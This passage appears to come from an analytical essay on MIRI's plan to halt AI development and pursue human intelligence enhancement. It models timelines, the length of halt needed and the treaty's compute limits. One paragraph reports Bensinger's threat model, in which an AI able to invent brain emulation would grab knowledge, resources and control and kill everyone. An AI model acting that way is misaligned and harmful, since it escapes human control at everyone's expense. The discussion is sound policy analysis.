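The same paper argues that delaying superintelligence tends to reduce total existential risk if the risk from AI is large compared with all the others, and tends to increase it otherwise. MIRI's view of AI clearly fits the first case. If other catastrophes had, say, a 0.1 per cent chance each year of ending civilisation, 20 extra years would add about 2 percentage points of risk from them. That is small compared with the gains from a halt, except with very short timelines and the slowest routes.

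### Adding the chances that a route works and helps

To succeed, a route must come first, it must work, and its people must be able to solve alignment. Multiplying the three chances gives a rough overall figure. The table uses Soares's median and lead times from 2021. The last two chances in each row are invented, though they roughly follow the evidence on each method.

| Route | Lead time | Comes first | Works | Helps | All three |
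|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round of embryo selection | 25 years | 38% | 100% | 2% | 0.8% |
| Repeated selection or editing many variants | 35 years | 26% | 50% | 50% | 6.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 30 years | 31% | 20% | 50% | 3% |
| Editing adult brains | 20 years | 46% | 10% | 50% | 2% |

The factors can be compared by how much the result would improve if one doubt were removed. For a single round of selection, the main doubt is whether a gain of a few IQ points helps, and removing it would multiply the result by 50. For the stronger genetic methods, timing matters most. A guarantee of coming first would multiply the result by almost 4, compared with 2 for either of the other factors. For emulation and adult editing, the main doubt is whether they would work at all.

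With shorter timelines, timing becomes the main doubt for more of the routes. If the median is 9 years, emulation has only a 10 per cent chance of coming first, so its timing is more doubtful than its feasibility. If the median is 2 years, timing is the main doubt for all four routes. Other guesses would move these boundaries. For instance, someone who gave emulation a 50 per cent chance of working would consider timing the main doubt even with Soares's median.

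These figures also leave out the time the enhanced people would need to do the research. If they need 15 years, every result in the table falls by a further 44 per cent, and the stronger genetic methods drop to about 3.6 per cent. With a median of 9 years, those 15 years would cut each result by 69 per cent.

Given the dates that MIRI's leaders stated in 2021, human-first routes had a chance of between one in five and two in five of arriving in time. That was worth considering for an institute that had run out of good plans. To justify ignoring these routes, MIRI would have needed another reason, such as doubts about feasibility, a better use for its money, or privately held dates much earlier than Soares's.

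In 2021 Soares also put the chance of a catastrophe from AI by 2070 at about 77 per cent, and said that most of humanity's chance of survival came from having more time than he expected. If so, needing extra time should not count heavily against a plan.

### How far to trust the lead times

The lead times are guesses, and they are probably too short, because most of them assume that some missing technical step arrives on schedule. But uncertainty about a lead time slightly raises a slow route's chance of arriving before AGI. If the median time to AGI is 18 years, a route that certainly takes 40 years has a 21 per cent chance of coming first. A route that is equally likely to take 25 or 55 years also averages 40, but its chance is 25 per cent, because the possibility of finishing early adds more than the possibility of finishing late takes away.

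AI might also shorten the lead times. One reader of MIRI's 2024 strategy update suggested that the last models built before a pause could speed up research on uploading. The reader asked at what point it would be best to pause, since a later pause would provide better tools but increase the danger. Developers might also aim for an AI that was superhuman only at neuroscience.

Using AI to speed up the work would help emulation much more than the genetic routes. With a median of 9 years to AGI, halving the 30 years that emulation needs would raise its chance of coming first from 10 to 31 per cent. Halving the technical work in a 35-year genetic programme would save perhaps 5 years, because the children would still have to grow up, and would raise the chance only from 7 to 10 per cent.

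MIRI has a reason to distrust such help. Bensinger uses inventing fast whole brain emulation as his example of a dangerous task. He argues that almost any plan powerful enough to achieve it would also involve acquiring knowledge, resources and control, and that carrying out a random plan of this kind would very probably kill everyone. On his view, an AI that could do most of the work would already be the kind of AI the halt was supposed to prevent. Weaker AI could still save time on jobs such as tracing neurons, which software already does.

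The model also assumes that work on a route does not change the date of AGI, although it could move the date either way.

### The case for paying for slow routes anyway

Benson-Tilsen thinks people should invest in enhancement even if AGI will probably come first. He built a model much like this one in *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022), but used it to estimate how much starting earlier would help. He assumes there is no chance of success in the first 20 years after a method of enhancement exists. The enhanced people then work through ten successive stages of research, which take an average of two years each.

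With a 5 per cent chance of AGI each year, which puts its median arrival about 13.5 years away, having the method in 5 years instead of 10 lowers the risk of catastrophe by 2.3 percentage points. With a 3 per cent yearly chance, having it in 10 years instead of 15 lowers the risk by 3.1 points. Under the first set of assumptions, the plan as a whole has about an 8 per cent chance of succeeding before AGI arrives if the method takes 10 years, and about 10 per cent if it takes 5.

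Benson-Tilsen assumes that AGI will certainly be disastrous unless the plan succeeds, and that enhanced people would very probably solve alignment within 50 years. He says anyone who doubts either assumption should reduce the figures. It is also unclear whether money could make the method available five years sooner.

In the simpler model, speeding up a 25-year route helps most when the median wait for AGI is almost exactly the one Soares forecasts, even though his forecast looks like a reason to give up on such a route. Saving a year adds most to the chance of coming first when the median wait is about 0.7 times the lead time, or about 17 years for a 25-year route. Each year saved then adds about 1.5 percentage points. With a median of 9 years, it adds about 1.2 points, and with a median of 2 years, less than a hundredth of a point.

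In later writing, Benson-Tilsen argues that if everyone believes AGI is coming soon and picks the project that looks best on that belief, slow projects get no money or effort, even if the belief is correct. A sensible portfolio would give them some. He asks whether you would prefer to be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th working on AI regulation or the third working to speed up human enhancement. He also thinks that if AGI is only five years away, very few plans can succeed, so extra effort is better spent on cases where AGI is further away.

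He rejects confident short timelines, such as a chance of more than 80 per cent that AGI arrives within 15 years, which in the model means a median of less than about 6.5 years. He points out that even if AGI had a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, reaching safety in 40 years instead of 50 would raise the chance of getting there before AGI by almost one percentage point. With a median of 2 years, the same improvement would raise it by only about one in a million, so his argument depends on rejecting the shortest forecasts or on obtaining a halt.

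The usual reply is that the money would do more good elsewhere. In the discussion of MIRI's 2024 update, one commenter thought uploading and serious enhancement were many decades away and extremely dangerous AI only a few years away, and so favored campaigning for a pause. The commenter accepted that several generations of embryo selection might produce much smarter people within a century or two, but said these people would still think a million times more slowly than machines.

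Another commenter on MIRI's update wanted more support for ordinary alignment researchers. The commenter argued that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches, many of them with similar assumptions, so the field's failure so far was weak evidence that unenhanced people couldn't solve the problem. Einstein, Newton and Darwin had all made sudden progress that their contemporaries did not expect. The commenter thought researchers might solve alignment, or at least become much less confused about it, within ten years.

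In the model, a median of 9 years gives a ten-year project a 46 per cent chance of finishing before AGI, and gives 25 years of enhancement followed by 15 of research a 5 per cent chance. Enhanced people would have to be about ten times as likely to solve the problem for the slower plan to be the better use of money. With a median of 18 years, they would have to be about three times as likely. Yudkowsky and Soares might well accept either ratio, since they think ordinary researchers are bad at telling a real solution from a false one. Someone who gives ordinary researchers a 20 per cent chance of success could not accept the tenfold ratio, because enhanced people would then need a 200 per cent chance.

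Waiting could also make sense if AGI turns out to be far away, because a richer world would have decades to fund enhancement and money spent today may add little to the eventual total. But later money cannot make children grow up faster, and some early steps are cheap. Early funding could save years on projects like GeneSmith's example, a promising method that stalled for lack of $4 million.

The reader who asked about uploading thought it might be better to build up the field before a pause than to wait for one. Scientists could start from nothing once an indefinite pause began, but the reader thought a short or fragile pause was more likely, and researchers would need to be ready when it started. Benson-Tilsen similarly argues that bringing a solution forward by a year is worth as much as making the pause last a year longer.

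## How MIRI's verdict changed once it called for a halt

In April 2022 Yudkowsky had little patience with people who hoped that governments would stop AGI. In the comments under "Death with Dignity", he told them to start by getting a ban on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, before moving on to much harder problems like AGI. He said they would gain experience if they succeeded and lose their dangerous optimism sooner if they failed. Eleven months later he called for a worldwide halt. By January 2024 he and Soares both wanted enhanced humans to do the alignment work.

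### A moratorium with an exception for biology

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Yudkowsky thought it asked for far too little and didn't sign it. In a TIME article on 29 March, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the big GPU clusters, track every GPU sold and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, then lower the cap as algorithms improved. They would also have to be willing to bomb a data centre in a country outside the agreement, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation.

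AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its present abilities. Yudkowsky thought making a superhuman AI safe enough not to kill everyone could very reasonably take at least half as long, so the moratorium might have to last 30 years or more.

Yudkowsky's article never mentions enhancing humans, but it leaves room for it. If he had complete freedom to write the law, he might allow AIs trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology, provided they had not learned from internet text and could not talk or plan. He would drop that exception if it complicated matters.

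The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Yudkowsky the next day and asked what the plan was once AI development had stopped. Yudkowsky said that nobody would solve alignment in a few years and that he hoped for human intelligence enhancement, which was why he had mentioned the biology exception. He doubted that there was time for genetically engineered humans, "but maybe?" He said that a sane planet would shut AI down and work on enhancement, but he did not think Earth was sane.

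He called enhancement one of several "Hail Mary passes", or desperate long shots. Another was using brain scanners to train people to notice when they are rationalising. AI companies might also release a billion kind and sensible chatbots onto Twitter, or somebody might scan and run a brain, then upgrade the copy or speed it up. He considered this last option quite dangerous but less lethal than AI. The brain-scanner training is aimed at the fault he sees in alignment researchers, which is that they mistake wrong answers for right ones. It would do little for raw intelligence, but nobody would have to wait for children to grow up.

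In an addendum two days after the article, he wrote that he did not expect governments to adopt his proposal. He had spent twenty years looking for other options because he doubted that this last resort was available. But he added that the ban would not need every country's consent if a coalition of nuclear powers was prepared to enforce it on the rest.

### MIRI's own account of the change

In January 2024 MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. The main aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI explained that, until recently, it had placed much more hope in a solution that relied on an aligned AI, because such an agreement would be so obviously difficult. It changed its mind because it had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution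 in time, and somewhat more hopeful about politics.

The political evidence came from 2023. Yudkowsky's article was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI scientists, had publicly warned of the danger. When Bourgon attended a forum at the US Senate, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened it by asking the guests for their probability of doom. Politicians were clearly listening, but shutting down an industry would require much more of them. MIRI thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to.

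The announcement also reported Soares's proposal that researchers stop trying to build AGI from scratch and pursue emulation or cognitive enhancement instead. He and Yudkowsky thought that humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of ability, though others at MIRI had different levels of hope. MIRI saw one bureaucratic advantage in the proposal, which was that regulators might struggle to recognise when it was safe to resume work on AI, whereas enhancement carries lower risks and has clearer criteria for success.

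That advantage seems smaller than MIRI suggested. Officials could confirm that an enhanced person was brilliant. But when that person eventually brought them a design for a superintelligence and said it was safe, they would be no better at checking it than they are now.

Readers asked why MIRI did not fund enhancement itself. The reply was that it would probably make more sense for MIRI to encourage others to do such work than to switch to it.

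### The interview and the book

By January 2025, human enhancement had become the most prominent part of Yudkowsky's case. Daniel Faggella interviewed him for The Trajectory's *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, part of a series on how to govern AGI. One listener said that Yudkowsky focused on the limits of human thinking and people's poor record of getting new projects right the first time, but objected that if overconfidence is the main problem, better organisations and habits might correct it without enhancing anyone.

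Yudkowsky and Soares raise human enhancement in Chapter 13 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on the book's website, they call any attempt to keep up with AIs doomed, but say that smarter people might help humanity find a way out. Elsewhere, *If Anyone Builds It* describes enhancement as "one of the most hopeful strategies available" and invites scientists, investors and policymakers to get in touch so that Yudkowsky and Soares can introduce them to one another.

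If Anyone Builds It calls enhancement the most promising of several paths that humanity should explore after shutting AI down, but says its success is very uncertain. Readers who dislike the idea can still support the shutdown and argue later over whether governments should ban or subsidise enhancement. The book also warns that enhancement would come too late to save anyone if a breakthrough in AI made the danger acute as early as 2028 or 2032.

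### Why the verdict improved as AGI came closer

MIRI's leaders began to recommend human enhancement around autumn 2023, although a plan that takes decades should look worse as AGI gets closer. By then, MIRI's researchers had a median forecast of nine years to AGI, and some had become more pessimistic after seeing GPT-4. Someone could conclude that timelines had never been the main objection, and that MIRI had passed over enhancement for another reason, such as a preference for its own research or for an AI-based pivotal act.

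Alternatively, the verdict may have changed because a halt removes the deadline. In the inequality L + W ≤ T + D, a 30-year halt more than makes up for a forecast that has moved ten years closer. If so, the change confirms that the wait had been the problem.

The conditions that Yudkowsky and Soares attach to enhancement support this explanation. They recommend it only after AI development has stopped. Without a halt, their answer is much the same as Yudkowsky's in 2008, that AGI would come first. Benson-Tilsen also understands Yudkowsky this way, writing in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that Yudkowsky suggests enhancement as a main way out, or the main one, for a world that has "unstably delayed" AGI.

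There is little sign that Yudkowsky and Soares had learned something new about the technology. They mention talking to biotechnology researchers who see promising approaches, so they may have become more hopeful about feasibility. But a participant in one online discussion, who used to think about pivotal acts, described a change only in the order of events. The old plan was to use an aligned AGI to build fast emulations, which would finish the work on alignment. The participant no longer thought alignment was tractable enough for that, and now wanted to stop AI and work on human enhancement until a later generation could handle the problem.

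It is hard to credit the prospect of a halt with changing MIRI's verdict, because MIRI's leaders hardly expected one. A reviewer on LessWrong later compared Yudkowsky's scornful 2022 comment with his TIME article. Yudkowsky replied that he was still not very optimistic about policy, and added, "There is just nothing else left."

However, even a small rise in the political chances of a long halt could considerably improve the prospects of enhancement. A 5 per cent chance of an immediate 40-year halt adds only two years to the average delay. But with a median of nine years to AGI, it raises the chance that a 40-year plan finishes first from about 5 per cent to about 9 per cent.

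MIRI's loss of hope in technical work also made enhancement look better by comparison. If a technical plan's chance of success fell from 10 per cent to 1 per cent while enhancement's stayed at 2 per cent, enhancement would become the better choice. This could have happened whether AGI was ten years away or fifty, although MIRI's phrase "in time" suggests that the deadline was part of the reason technical work looked hopeless.

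Yudkowsky had also become more pessimistic about ordinary researchers. In a post that Wei Dai quoted in the discussion of the 2024 announcement, he wrote that he no longer believed this civilisation would solve alignment with 30 to 50 years of hard work. He thought it would need to enhance people's intelligence first, because its academic bureaucracy could not tell real alignment work from bogus work. If he is right, a halt without enhancement only postpones the disaster, no matter how far away AGI is.

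Soares had been less pessimistic about the problem itself in 2022, when he called alignment a normal problem of mastering a scientific field, perhaps somewhat trickier than most. He said he was pessimistic because nobody seemed to be working on the hard parts.

Dai thought that MIRI had once been overconfident about solving alignment quickly and was now probably overconfident about how difficult it was. If ordinary researchers could solve it within 30 years, a 30-year halt might be enough without enhancing anyone.

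MIRI's stated reasons therefore fit the timing explanation better than the claim that timelines never mattered. They do not isolate the effect of timing, however, because MIRI became more hopeful about a halt and less hopeful about the alternatives at the same time, and either change would have favoured enhancement.

### How long the halt would have to last

A halt has to last long enough for the research as well as the lead time. The table allows 15 years for the research and assumes that work on the route starts when the halt does. It also assumes that AGI is five years away at that point and that AI makes no progress until the halt ends.

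| Route | Lead time | With 15 years of research | Halt needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing adult brains | 15–20 years or more | 30–35 years | 25–30 years |
| One round of embryo selection | 20–25 | 35–40 | 30–35 |
| Editing many variants in embryos | 24–32 | 39–47 | 34–42 |
| Repeated selection | 30–35 | 45–50 | 40–45 |
| Whole brain emulation, optimistic | 20–25 | 35–40 | 30–35 |
| Whole brain emulation, with delays | 40–75 | 55–90 | 50–85 |

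One round of selection would require a shorter halt than repeated selection, but it would produce people little different from today's best researchers. The routes most likely to help would take about 35 years or more, unless emulation or adult editing went very well.

A partial halt would not buy nearly enough time. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's governance team drafted a treaty and estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates of what a partial delay could achieve are close to the three months or two years that Yudkowsky had suggested in 2021, but MIRI was now asking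 for a global halt.

Scher's team want to postpone superintelligence until the critical problems of alignment are solved, which they say could take decades. A human-first route would need about that long.

The halt would also have to be nearly complete. If AGI is five years away at the normal pace and secret projects keep AI advancing at a fifth of that pace, AGI arrives after 25 years. A 35-year plan can finish first only if progress stays below a seventh of the normal pace.

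### What the halt would forbid and allow

Under the draft treaty, nobody could train an AI with more than 10^24 operations, and any training run above 10^22 would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, was trained with roughly 4 × 10^24 operations, which is over the upper limit. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

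A fixed limit on training compute would soon stop working if researchers kept improving their algorithms. Algorithms have recently become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 operations would achieve about as much in four years as one of 10^26 does now. Yudkowsky made a similar point when he warned Patel that a cap introduced after GPT-5 might leave much less time before AI became dangerous. OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, so a halt that began now would come after the point he warned about.

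According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the treaty therefore also restricts research on better AI chips, decentralised training, and methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It explicitly permits narrow uses of AI such as medical diagnosis and scientific discovery, and the body that runs the treaty could authorise specialised training runs for medical purposes. In 2023 Yudkowsky had been willing to give up his exception for biology, so the later draft is more favourable to enhancement than his original proposal.

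The limits on computing power would hardly affect the genetic routes. Comparing ten million genetic variants across a million people takes about 10^13 basic steps for each pass through the data, a billionth of the level at which monitoring begins. Narrow AI could also help design gene editors.

Emulation is harder to fit within the treaty. Software for tracing neurons would count as a narrow use, but a human emulation running at 10^19 operations a second would perform 10^24 operations in about 28 hours. The treaty limits training, and running an emulation is not obviously training. But an emulated researcher who can learn constantly adjusts the connections in a very large network, so inspectors would have to decide whether that counts as training. At an estimated 20,000 GPUs per emulation, a team of 200 would also need about four million GPUs, and the ban on research into better chips would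 make that number hard to reduce.

A more serious conflict is that the treaty might forbid research on how synapses learn, because that research could show developers how to train AI more efficiently. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* raises a similar worry, that half-understood findings about how brains represent information might inspire AI researchers before biologists could finish their work. Enforcing this restriction strictly could stop the research that emulation most needs, but ignoring it could help someone build AGI in secret.

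### Whether governments would agree, and for how long

Scher and colleagues at MIRI wrote in November 2025 that the political will for their proposed agreement did not yet exist. They thought the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that delay would make it harder to enforce, because chips would spread to more places and AI would begin to speed up its own development.

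The treaty would start with the United States and China, which would govern it by unanimous consent and press other countries to join. In May 2026 MIRI described how they might get there:

1. Both countries promise not to use AI for attacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking their own chips.
2. Their officials set up secure channels and warn each other of major training runs.
3. They negotiate limits on training and test ways of checking compliance.
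4. They turn those limits into a treaty and bring in other countries.

Each of these steps looks achievable on its own, but together they use up the years before AGI. MIRI says that a near miss, public pressure or better-informed politicians could speed things up, and that governments often lack the will for a policy until suddenly they have it. That is true, but it gives no reason to expect the change before AGI arrives. One participant in the discussion of the Trajectory interview could barely see a route to a ban, and saw no route to one thorough enough to stop reckless developers for ten or twenty years.

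Once signed, the treaty would have to last through nearly nine American presidential terms and 11 of its three-yearly reviews to keep a halt in place for 35 years. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, during which the others could take steps to make sure it did not keep the means to build a superintelligence. Those steps might work against a small country, but it is hard to see who would take them against the United States or China.

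If the halt had a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting 35 years would be about 49 per cent. At 5 per cent a year, the chance would be 17 per cent. A 90 per cent chance would require a yearly risk of only 0.3 per cent. The treaties that MIRI uses as models have mixed records. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, though North Korea left it and built nuclear weapons. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles ended in 2019, after the United States withdrew.

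A lasting halt could bring its own dangers. Another participant in the same discussion feared that more and more countries would fall under permanent dictatorships, which could use existing technology to control their people far more effectively than any past regime. GeneSmith replied that the world had been growing more democratic and that aligned AGI would itself probably lead to a global dictatorship. Scher's team accept that their treaty creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but think the present course creates more.

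### What to do before a halt begins

If a halt might not last, it makes sense to start work on enhancement before the halt begins. Suppose a plan needs a 35-year halt, and starting early reduces that to 30 years. If the halt has a 2 per cent risk of collapsing each year, the chance that it lasts long enough rises from 49 to 55 per cent. With a 5 per cent yearly risk, the chance rises from 17 to 21 per cent. With a yearly risk of only 0.3 per cent, it rises by little more than one percentage point.

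GeneSmith, who still thought that ordinary people working now were most likely to solve alignment, said it would be unfortunate to get a pause and have no plan for using it. But early work on enhancement could make a halt harder to obtain. Many people who would support a ban on superintelligence dislike the idea of engineering children, and a campaign that demanded both might lose their support. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this by asking only for agreement on the shutdown. MIRI's list of what the world could do with the time gained through its treaty includes stronger international coordination, more resilient infrastructure and research on safe AI, but not enhancement.

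The genetic routes are the easiest to begin before a halt, because collecting better data on intelligence and learning to turn stem cells into eggs or embryos would give AI developers little help. Emulation researchers could also map the wiring of animal brains before then, but it would be safer to wait until a halt is in force to study how synapses learn.
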